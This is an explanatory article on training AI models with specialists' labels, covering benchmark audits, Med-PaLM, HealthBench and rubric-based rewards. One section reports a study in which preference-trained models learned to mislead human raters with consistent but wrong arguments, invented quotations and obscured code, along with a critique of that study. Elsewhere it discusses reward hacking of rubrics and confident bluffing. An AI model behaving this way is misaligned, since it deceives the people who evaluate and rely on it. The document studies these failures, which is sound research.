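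| Correction | Beside "Ibuprofen is fine with food", she writes "No, food doesn't remove the bleeding risk" | Where this draft goes wrong | Whether the parts she didn't mark are right or she overlooked them |
| Rubric | 5 points for advising against ibuprofen, 3 for mentioning bleeding, 2 for suggesting paracetamol | Which features matter, and how much | Anything she didn't think to list |
| Checkable answer | "Should someone on warfarin take ibuprofen, yes or no?" Key: no | Whether the final answer is right | The reason, and what to take instead |

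Supervised fine-tuning on the written answer scores the model on every word. Replacing "Avoid" with "Take" reverses the advice but changes only one word, and the label doesn't mark that word as more important than the others.

Preferences have a different gap. A common scoring model assumes that the doctor prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers. Only the difference between the scores matters. If she prefers A 88% of the time, the difference is about 2, but the scores could be 2 and 0 or −8 and −10. Comparisons alone therefore can't teach a model that both answers are too dangerous to give.

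A rubric can score any number of new answers, whereas a correction applies to one draft. But an answer that earns all 10 points could still recommend naproxen, a similar drug with the same danger. The checkable answer takes the least work to score, but it is also the easiest to get right for a bad reason. A model that answers "no" on the mistaken grounds that ibuprofen is addictive gets full marks, and a model that guesses gets full marks half the time.

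None of these labels records how sure the doctor was or what she looked up, unless the developer asks her. If she is mistaken, all five labels will reflect her mistake.

### Recruiting, paying and checking specialists

AI companies publish little about the labels they buy for training. The makers of expert-written tests describe their methods in more detail, and a test's answer key is the same kind of label as a checkable training answer.

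For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, collected 2,500 very hard questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions, each with a short answer and an explanation. The organisers wanted precise questions whose answers specialists would accept and nobody could simply look up. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to everyone whose question they accepted.

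For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers first tested questions on several leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then gave each remaining question one to three reviews, and organisers and trained reviewers made the final selection. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The answers also had to be ones that people couldn't look up, which presumably made checking harder.

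Contributors to FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, were paid directly. A forum post, *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, puts the payments at roughly $300 to $1,000. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. An independent check can therefore take about as long as solving the problem from scratch.

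### What the audits found

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent specialists to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers later ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

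Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, then examined the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then decided which questions to keep. Two independent teams proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle 689.

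Many of these repairs affected only the explanation, so 73% is not the share of answers that were wrong. The models' scores give a rough estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy on text-only questions rose from 33.4% on the original exam to 43.3% on the corrected one. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. If its accuracy on the rest stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the text-only questions (the overall gain of 9.95 points divided by the gain of 38.04 points on the changed questions). Most of the other models' scores give similar figures. Some of the 689 unsettled questions may be wrong too.

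The rise in scores is not independent proof that the new answers are right. The team used models to look for errors and suggest repairs, so the revised key may have moved towards answers that models tend to give. But if most of the repairs are sound, the original key often marked GPT-5.2's correct answers as wrong. Training on that key would have penalised the model for giving correct answers where the key's author had made mistakes.

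Zhai and colleagues rejected the experts' explanations more often than their answers. Among the questions that didn't pass unchanged, they rejected 65.9% of the explanations and 36.8% of the answers in mathematics, and 66.4% and 38.2% in biology and medicine. Some of the faults were missing steps or bad notation, which are less serious than a false conclusion. Still, fine-tuning a model on the explanations would teach it these faults, which could be avoided by rewarding only the final answer.

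Epoch AI found errors on a similar scale in its FrontierMath problems. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported in June that, after human review, Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. The rate was about the same for the hardest tier (19 of 50) as for the rest (128 of 300).

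The exam questions were at the edge of what specialists know, so these rates probably overstate how often a specialist is wrong about routine matters like the warfarin question, which any pharmacist could answer. But the exam's contributors put their names to their questions, and reviewers looked at every one, which may be more care than an ordinary training label gets.

### How a difficulty filter collects errors

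Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that models failed, which probably explains part of its error rate. A model can fail because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and the rule lets in both kinds of question.

Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and 5% had a wrong answer key. Models would rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, so nearly all of these 3,500 questions would pass. The filter would raise the share of questions with wrong keys from 5% to 27%, and human reviewers have only a few minutes per question to find them.

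The same thing can happen in training. A developer may discard examples that a model already gets right, since it has little to learn from them. This saves money, but the remaining examples contain a larger share of wrong labels.

### Errors and real disagreements

Some of the faults Zhai and colleagues found were plain errors. One chemistry question gave incorrect molecular masses, so its conditions contradicted one another. Any chemist who redid the calculation would agree that the question needed fixing.

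Another correction is more debatable. Speculative decoding is a way of speeding up a language model, in which one model drafts tokens and a second decides whether to accept them. It accepts each token with probability

min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two probabilities are those that the second and first models give the token. The question asked how often the second model accepts a token if both are the same model. The official answer was slightly less than always, because rounding on a graphics chip can make the two probabilities differ. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly always, because in theory the probabilities are equal. That is the better answer to a question about the algorithm, but an engineer who thought it was about real hardware could defend the original.

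Even mathematicians can disagree about whether an answer passes. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a group who met at Harvard to grade AI-written proofs. They accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to fix. Some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

Averaging several specialists' labels works well against independent errors. Suppose doctors estimate a patient's yearly risk of serious bleeding. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and all the doctors share a tendency to guess 1 point too high. The expected squared error of the average of *n* estimates is

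1² + 2²/*n*

| Doctors | Expected squared error | Typical error (its square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.2 points |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.0 point |

Four doctors are clearly better than one, but even a hundred can't remove an error they all share. Their close agreement may also make the result look more certain than it is.

Averaging does more harm when experts really disagree. Suppose the patient on warfarin has fallen twice, and ten doctors rate from 1 to 5 whether he should stay on the drug. Five worry mostly about a stroke and answer 5, while five worry mostly about bleeding and answer 1. The average is 3, the same as if all ten had no opinion, so a model trained on it learns to sound undecided even though none of the doctors is. If the doctors instead split six to four and the model is trained on the majority vote, it learns to recommend one option without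 learning the reasons for the other.

A good answer would explain the two risks and ask the patient which he fears more. To teach a model this, a developer has to keep each expert's label and the reasons behind it. Keeping the reasons also helps specialists find mistakes, because one who sees why a colleague gave a different answer can often tell whether either of them is wrong.

### When raters cannot check the answer

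Crowd workers are much cheaper than specialists, and developers have used their ratings to train and evaluate models. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what these ratings measure. Models summarised news articles, described products and wrote how-to guides. One group of crowd workers checked each answer for ten kinds of fault, and a separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5.

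Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The raters were paying attention, since they passed an attention check more than 97% of the time. But they could pass it without knowing the subject, because they only had to spot an answer to a different request.

Hosking and colleagues then instructed the models to write either assertively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of fault themselves and compared their results with the crowd workers'. The crowd workers missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect).

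The researchers called their own labels "expert", but they were experts in language models, not in the subjects of the answers. They also knew what they were testing. Their labels may therefore differ from the crowd's as much because they tried harder as because they knew more. The models are now old, but people's trust in a confident tone may change more slowly than the models do.

If raters reward confident errors, preference training could make a model better at persuading them without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then asked people to judge answers produced before and after the training.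 The 35 story raters were freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and had three minutes per answer. The ten program raters were students with Python experience and had ten minutes.

| Task and training reward | Rise in answers that raters approved | Wrong answers that raters accepted | All judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, scoring model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
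| Stories, general scoring model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. After training, the story models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented quotations. The program model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the few tests that raters tried. With the first scoring model, the raters did worse than chance.

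But the raters were probably limited more by time than by ability. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take an ordinary reader perhaps 15 minutes. The raters didn't have time to read them, so they could hardly check the arguments against them.

Later work casts serious doubt on whether preference training was to blame. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the scoring models never saw the stories. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and its reward didn't depend on the facts, it could only learn to make its answers sound right.

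They repeated the training with the general scoring model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. With the newer model but truncated stories, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the experiment with human raters, with the other scoring model, or on the programming task, where the code had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

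Wen and colleagues' raters did get worse, but the result is weak evidence about preference training in general. It is better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor whatever scores it has the information needed to check an answer. Specialists can lack that information too. A cardiologist who rates advice about a patient without seeing the patient's chart can judge only whether the advice sounds reasonable.

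Other comparisons suggest that knowledge of the subject also matters. In Schwitzgebel and colleagues' experiment, people without much philosophical training gave a high rating to a machine answer that experts on Dennett rated near the bottom, although neither group was judging whether it was true. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. A fair test would give specialists and laypeople the same answers to judge, with the same time and sources, and check their judgments against an independently established answer key.

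### Choosing whose labels to trust

A developer that hires specialists because it lacks their knowledge will find it hard to tell which of them are right. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose reasonably between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

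Novices have difficulty using experts' arguments because the arguments rest on claims they can't check. Goldman thought a novice might still learn something from how well each expert answers the other's objections. A developer can arrange such an exchange, but Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that the more assertive expert would have an unfair advantage.

Agreement among experts is useful only if they reach their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. A developer can have specialists from different backgrounds label questions separately, but can't easily find out whether they all learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

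Credentials are the easiest evidence to collect, and developers already use them. They help exclude people who know nothing about a subject, but they are weak evidence that a particular answer is right. Most contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had excellent credentials, and many of their answers were still wrong.

A developer can ask a doctor whether she takes money from a drug company, but the way the developer pays contributors can also create conflicts of interest. A prize for questions that models get wrong gives contributors a reason to write obscure ones. Wen and colleagues paid the story raters $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. This is a better incentive, but it works only when somebody already knows the answer.

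Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. A novice who can't follow the astronomy behind an eclipse forecast can still see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. A developer can similarly test a specialist's work by mixing in questions whose answers have been independently established, without telling her which they are.

Screening specialists reliably with a test takes many questions. Suppose a developer wants to keep specialists who are right 90% of the time and reject those who are right 80% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 18, the developer would wrongly reject about 32% of the better group and accept about 21% of the worse one. With 200 questions and a pass mark of 170, those error rates would fall to about 1% and 4%.

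A track record is also evidence mainly about questions like those in the test. If a cardiologist correctly answers 200 questions about established drug interactions, the developer has some reason to trust her about warfarin and ibuprofen. It has much less reason to trust her about a drug that came out last month, where it needs her most and has no answer key to test her with. The developer can save her predictions and check them when trial results arrive, but by then the model may have been giving patients her advice for years.

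## Whether training on expert-labelled material makes models more reliable

A developer could answer this question with a fairly simple experiment. Doctors write answers to several hundred health questions, and careful people without medical training answer the same questions at the same length, using a search engine. The developer fine-tunes one copy of a base model on the doctors' answers and another on the laypeople's. Both copies then answer a different kind of health question, and outside fact-checkers review the answers without knowing which copy wrote each one.

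Each part of the design rules out another explanation for an improvement. If the base models differ, the better one may have learned more medicine in pre-training. Without the laypeople's answers for comparison, any improvement might come from training on decent answers of any kind. If the doctors' answers are longer, the model may only learn to give longer answers. And if the test questions resemble the training questions, a good score doesn't show how well the model would answer questions about a drug that none of the training answers mention.

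No study described here does all of this. Most teams that train models on experts' answers want the best possible model, so they change several things at once and don't find out which one helped.

### Med-PaLM and its few dozen examples

Google's Med-PaLM, from 2022, is the best-known early attempt. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), Singhal, Azizi and colleagues started from Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that already followed general instructions. For training, five clinicians wrote example answers to questions the public asks, such as what a drug does or whether a symptom is serious. The journal version reports 65 training examples, and the preprint reports 40.

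The team left Flan-PaLM's weights unchanged and trained only a "soft prompt", a set of 100 artificial tokens placed before every question to steer the answer. The soft prompt has 1.84 million adjustable numbers, about three for every million weights in the model.

To test the result, the team took 140 new questions from the same three collections. Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a group of clinicians answered them. Nine other clinicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them, and each answer received one rating.

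| Clinicians' rating of the answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Leaves out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

The first three rows show improvements too large to be due to chance. The last row shows no such improvement, and Med-PaLM's answers contained inappropriate or incorrect content about 13 times as often as the clinicians' did. These results don't conflict, because an answer can agree with the consensus on its main point and still contain a wrong detail.

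The small rise in the last row doesn't show that training made the model less accurate, because each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points and the true rate could easily have fallen. Signs that the model had recalled something incorrectly became less frequent, falling from 23.1% to 16.9%, but this could also be due to chance. A study would need roughly 1,200 answers from each model to have a good chance of detecting a fall in errors from 16% to 12%, and this one had 140.

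Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM learned to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but create more opportunities for error. In one of their examples, a clinician answered a question about how to stop diarrhoea in three sentences, ending with a warning against treating an infection with Imodium. The raters considered this answer incomplete. Med-PaLM's much longer answer covered several causes and said when to see a doctor, but it recommended salted crisps just before advising against fatty food. It also didn't mention Imodium, so a patient with an infection might have been better off with the clinician's answer.

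Training on clinicians' examples didn't raise exam scores either. In a separate preliminary run, the team used such examples to train a soft prompt for multiple-choice medical exams. The model scored 67.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 67.6% without this training. The difference is about five questions out of 1,273.

Other changes, none of which required training on clinicians' answers, raised the same score much more. With a standard prompt, Flan-PaLM scored 35.4% at 8 billion parameters, 46.1% at 62 billion and 60.3% at 540 billion. Having the largest version work through each question 11 times and taking its most common answer raised its score to 67.6%. When the model answered each question 41 times and could decline the 45% of questions on which those answers agreed least, it got 82.5% of the rest right.

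Med-PaLM most likely learned what a good answer to a patient includes and drew on medical knowledge it already had, since a few dozen examples and a soft prompt could hardly have taught it much new medicine. That explanation would fit the conclusion of Gudibande and colleagues that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to express what it learned in pre-training.

But the study can't show that the examples had to come from clinicians. One of the three question collections already included answers by librarians, which could have provided a comparison. The team didn't use them, partly because the collections' existing answers came from inconsistent sources.

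The clinicians also discarded questions for which they couldn't write an ideal answer, for instance because nobody knew the information required. This probably improved the average example, but it removed the cases that could have taught the model how a good doctor responds to such questions.

### Med-PaLM 2

Five months later, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, reported that Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5% on MedQA, 19 points higher than its predecessor. The team built it on a new base model, PaLM 2, and fine-tuned it on 193,000 exam questions and 64 long answers to questions from the public. The long answers made up a quarter of the training mixture, so each one appeared about 1,000 times as often as a typical exam question.

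The higher exam score is weak evidence of the long answers' value because so many things changed at once. The version that scored 86.5% was trained only on MedQA questions, not on the long answers. The base version of OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model without special medical training, scored 86.1%.

Physicians also compared pairs of answers to 1,066 questions from the public. They preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to other physicians' on eight of nine criteria. For example, they judged that Med-PaLM 2's answer better reflected the medical consensus 72.9% of the time. The physicians' answers again did better on the ninth criterion, inaccurate or irrelevant content.

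When raters compared answers from Med-PaLM 2 and the first Med-PaLM, they judged Med-PaLM 2's answer to have more inaccurate or irrelevant content in 18.4% of pairs, and Med-PaLM's in 21.5%. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). But when clinicians rated answers individually, Med-PaLM 2's showed significantly less incorrect recall and reasoning, so the newer model was probably more accurate in some respects.

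Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that Med-PaLM 2's answers may have been rated more highly than physicians' answers partly because they were longer. On a subset of 140 questions, the model's median answer was 794 characters long, compared with about 338 for the physicians. The researchers had also asked the physicians to write for an average reader, without telling them about a particular patient. A doctor who knew the patient's history might have written a shorter, more useful answer.

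The team did test the models on 240 questions unlike those in training, which it wrote to provoke harmful or biased answers on subjects such as medical misinformation, drug use and unequal access to care. Physicians rated 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers as carrying a low risk of harm, compared with 79.4% of Med-PaLM's. The new base model may account for most of this improvement.

Both studies are now history. A developer today would start from a far more knowledgeable model, which leaves clinicians less to teach.

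### Doctors' criteria as a test

For HealthBench, released in 2025, OpenAI asked doctors to write criteria for grading answers instead of writing the answers themselves. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians had worked in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes something a good answer should do or a bad one might do, and carries positive or negative points.

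HealthBench measures performance, so a high score doesn't show that expert training produced it. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the average scores of leading models doubled within a year. But it also reports that worst-case performance was a third lower, which matters because a patient who asks only once may get one of the bad answers. The paper also reports that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

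A later version, HealthBench Professional, covers questions that clinicians ask in their work. It has 525 cases and adjusts scores for answer length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports results on this benchmark from April 2026.

| Who answered | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
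| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians earned less than half of the available points on criteria written by their own profession. Either doctors can list more features of a good answer than they include when they write one, or the criteria include things that a sensible doctor would leave out. Either way, a model that learned to reproduce these physicians' answers would score about 44, which is lower than GPT-5.4's score. If the score is a good measure of quality, models should not be trained to imitate doctors' answers.

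GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher in ChatGPT for Clinicians than alone. That product can search millions of peer-reviewed sources, so much of the gain may come from looking things up, though The Decoder notes that the cause is unclear. OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own models. The cases are also unusual, because doctors deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models in about a third of them, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their normal rate.

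OpenAI's more recent claims have the same weakness. In June 2026 it said that a panel of physicians had reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of other physicians. It also said that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* points out that this figure comes from OpenAI's own monitoring and that nobody outside the company has verified it. The figure also doesn't show how common these problems were, since a 71% fall could be from 10% to about 3% or from 1% to about 0.3%.

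The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that doctors have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for OpenAI. This is over 10,000 times the number of examples behind Med-PaLM. So much expert work probably had some effect, but OpenAI also replaced the model during the same period, so its figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the doctors.

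### How a rubric becomes a reward

Developers can also train on such criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper, sets out how this extends ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program checks a single final answer. A typical version works as follows:

1. A specialist, or a model with a specialist's guidance, writes a rubric for each training question and gives each criterion a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the question.
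3. A second model, the grader, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. Software divides the points earned by the points available, which gives each answer a reward.
5. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

For *k* criteria, the reward is

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where *w* is the weight of a criterion and *c* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, checking a final answer against a key is the special case with one criterion and a weight of 1.

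The earlier rubric for the patient on warfarin gave 5 points for advising against ibuprofen, 3 for mentioning bleeding and 2 for suggesting paracetamol. Suppose the model writes these four answers.

| Answer | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid ibuprofen because of bleeding, and take paracetamol | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Avoid ibuprofen because of bleeding, and take naproxen | 0.8 | +0.1 |
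| Avoid ibuprofen, and take paracetamol | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ibuprofen is fine, but watch for bleeding | 0.3 | −0.4 |

Training would make the second answer more likely, even though naproxen is dangerous for the same reason as ibuprofen. The third answer is safe, but training would not make it more likely. Adding a penalty of 8 points for recommending a similar drug would reduce the second answer's reward to 0, below the new average of 0.5. But the specialist has to think of this penalty in advance, and of similar penalties for thousands of other questions.

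Even a complete rubric may let strengths cancel out a serious fault. An answer that mentions bleeding and paracetamol but never advises against ibuprofen still gets half marks. *ClinConsensus* calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory in this sense. The paper's own test of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases requires an answer to meet several conditions together, so extra detail can't make up for leaving out something essential.

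*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench on different grounds, because its physicians chose the criteria and weights without stating a rationale or formally linking them to medical evidence. *GAPS* derives its rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes them easier to check and keeps one doctor's habits out of them. This doesn't help when the guideline is wrong, as guidelines based on the old view of ulcers would have been.

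There is some evidence that rubrics help in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used answer keys for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, a combination that worked better than either kind of reward alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. Such rubrics address the problem of a model giving the right advice about warfarin for the wrong reason.

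Researchers have also begun to use specialists' rubrics to train agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference on AI in finance, describes this approach. A "dense" reward gives credit for partial progress, so an agent that finds the right accounts but miscalculates a ratio can learn from what it did well. This makes learning easier, but the quality of the partial credit depends on how well the specialist has defined progress.

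The main worry is that a model may learn to satisfy a rubric without becoming more correct. Ji and colleagues found that expert personas raised scores for expert depth without clearly making answers more correct, so a gap between scores and correctness can appear even without training. Reinforcement learning could widen it because it favours whatever scores well.

A fair test would train a model on rubrics written by one group of specialists, then have other people check the facts in its answers, both in the same field and in a different one. If the rubric score rose by 20 points and the number of false claims stayed the same, the model would have learned to cover the expected topics. No study described here reports this comparison. OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) does report rubric scores and false claims separately, with one evaluation for HealthBench and another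 for hallucinations.

### Training directly for factual accuracy

Another approach builds preference pairs in which the better answer is the more accurate one. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that doesn't need a separate scoring model. For each pair, DPO adjusts the model to reduce

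−log σ(β × [log(P_new(chosen) / P_old(chosen)) − log(P_new(rejected) / P_old(rejected))])

Here P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the model gives an answer before and after the adjustment. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If an adjustment doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the part in square brackets rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39, and the penalty falls.

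The formula has no term for truth. It works the same way whether the chosen answer is more accurate, more polite or just longer, so what the model learns depends on how the developer selects the pairs.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) shows that using DPO to train a model to prefer more factual answers can teach it to write much less. The study had a model write ten answers to each question and used an automatic checker to score their factuality. The more factual answers tended to be shorter because they contained fewer false statements. The study therefore restricted which pairs of answers it used and dropped questions with no suitable pair, leaving about 3,700 pairs.

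A measure of reliability has to count both false claims and missing ones. Suppose one answer makes 20 claims, of which 16 are true, and another makes only five of those 16. The second answer is 100% accurate and the first only 80%, but the second leaves out 11 true claims that the reader may have needed. Med-PaLM's change went the other way, adding information without removing errors.

*FLAME*, an earlier paper by Lin and colleagues, also compared preference training for different goals and found a similar conflict. Training only for following instructions encouraged long, detailed answers, and training only for accuracy discouraged false claims. Either goal could come at the expense of the other. Training for both together improved accuracy and instruction-following. Lin and colleagues report that Tian and colleagues' method made answers more factual but made the model worse at following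 instructions.

DPO normally treats each answer as a whole, so if a chosen answer has nine true sentences and one false one, training reinforces all ten. *Mask-DPO* (2025) instead applies factual labels to each sentence, so training can treat the false sentence differently from the true ones.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each answer as factual or not, and uses the labels to correct pairs in which raters preferred the less factual answer, perhaps because it was clearer or more confident. This suggests having laypeople judge whether an answer is clear and a specialist judge only whether it is true.

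Most of this work used automatic checks instead of specialists, so it is poor evidence about expert labels in particular. But it shows that a label's content can matter more than who supplied it. If a doctor picks the more reassuring of two answers, the model learns no more about accuracy than it would from anyone else making that choice. It learns more from a program that checks each claim against a reliable source.

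### Giving better labellers more weight

Another way to find out what expertise contributes is to train on labels from people of varying skill. Developers often combine such labels by majority vote. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time and two laypeople are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority vote of all three is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the doctor alone. The best rule is to follow the doctor even when both laypeople disagree with her.

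*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that estimates each labeller's expertise while training the model. It requires a record of who supplied each label, but not an answer key. On three text-classification datasets labelled by real crowd workers of varying skill, it beat the strongest alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average. On five sets of questions with simulated labelling errors, it did better than ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The gains were larger for more capable models.

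These results support the modest claim that more reliable labels produce a more accurate model. The experiments didn't involve specialists answering difficult questions, and the errors in the second were artificial. Such a method may also misjudge an expert when there is no answer key. If the two laypeople share a misconception, their labels agree with each other and the doctor's look wrong.

### Where the direct comparison is missing

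The table sets out what the main studies compared. Under "perceived quality" it gives people's preferences or rubric scores, which may partly reflect accuracy.

| Study | Kind of label | Comparison | Effect on factual accuracy | Effect on perceived quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, Med-PaLM | A few dozen answers by clinicians | The same model without them | Mixed: agreement with consensus rose from 61.9% to 92.6%, but incorrect content didn't fall | Laypeople found 80.3% of answers helpful, up from 60.6% |
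| Singhal and colleagues, Med-PaLM 2 | 64 long answers and 193,000 exam questions | Med-PaLM, which had a different base model | Higher exam scores, but no significant change in inaccurate or irrelevant content in paired comparisons | Physicians preferred it to Med-PaLM on eight of nine criteria |
| HealthBench Professional, as reported by The Decoder | Physicians' rubrics, used as a test | Models and physicians | Not reported separately | GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and physicians 43.7 |
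| Lin and colleagues | Automatic checks of biographies | The same model before preference training | Supported claims rose from 39.1% to 41.6% | Training for accuracy alone can weaken instruction-following |
| Ghiasvand and colleagues | Crowd workers' labels, weighted by estimated skill | The strongest alternative method | 2.9 points higher on text classification | Not applicable |

The medical studies lack a comparison with a second copy of the model, trained on equally careful answers by people who aren't doctors. Without it, Med-PaLM's improvement could be due to the clinicians' knowledge or to 65 well-organised examples that a good health journalist could have written. None of the studies described here in law, science or finance isolates the effect of specialists' labels, so the medical results are the best available guide to those fields, though they may not apply there.

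Some experiments without specialists come closer to the right design. In *FLAME*, Lin and colleagues changed how well informed the training text was but not who wrote it, and the better-informed text made the model slightly less accurate. Becker and colleagues found that training only on claims the model had already learned helped. Wang and colleagues compared sound human answers with flawed ones, but measured misalignment rather than accuracy.

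These results give a reason to doubt that training on doctors' answers would produce the more reliable model in the experiment. Doctors would make fewer mistakes than laypeople, but they would also include more facts that the model doesn't know, and learning to state such facts can teach it to guess. Which effect is larger probably depends on the model. The doctors' accuracy should matter more for a model that already knows nearly everything they write, but if the model is small or the field of medicine is new, training on the laypeople's simpler answers might make it more reliable.

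## What training a reliable expert simulator would require

Choosing between doctors' answers and laypeople's is only one of the decisions a developer has to make. The failures described so far suggest six requirements for a reliable expert simulator.

| Requirement | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| The model has the relevant knowledge in its weights or can find it by searching | Imitation teaches an expert's manner but few of her facts |
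| Training answers contain only what the model knows or can look up | The model learns to state facts it doesn't have, and so to guess |
| The developer measures how often the labels are wrong | Training penalises the model for being right where a specialist was mistaken |
| Rewards favour admitting ignorance over guessing confidently | Accuracy scoring makes bluffing pay |
| An honest, well-meaning adviser could have written every example answer | Harmful or flattering examples change how the model behaves on other subjects |
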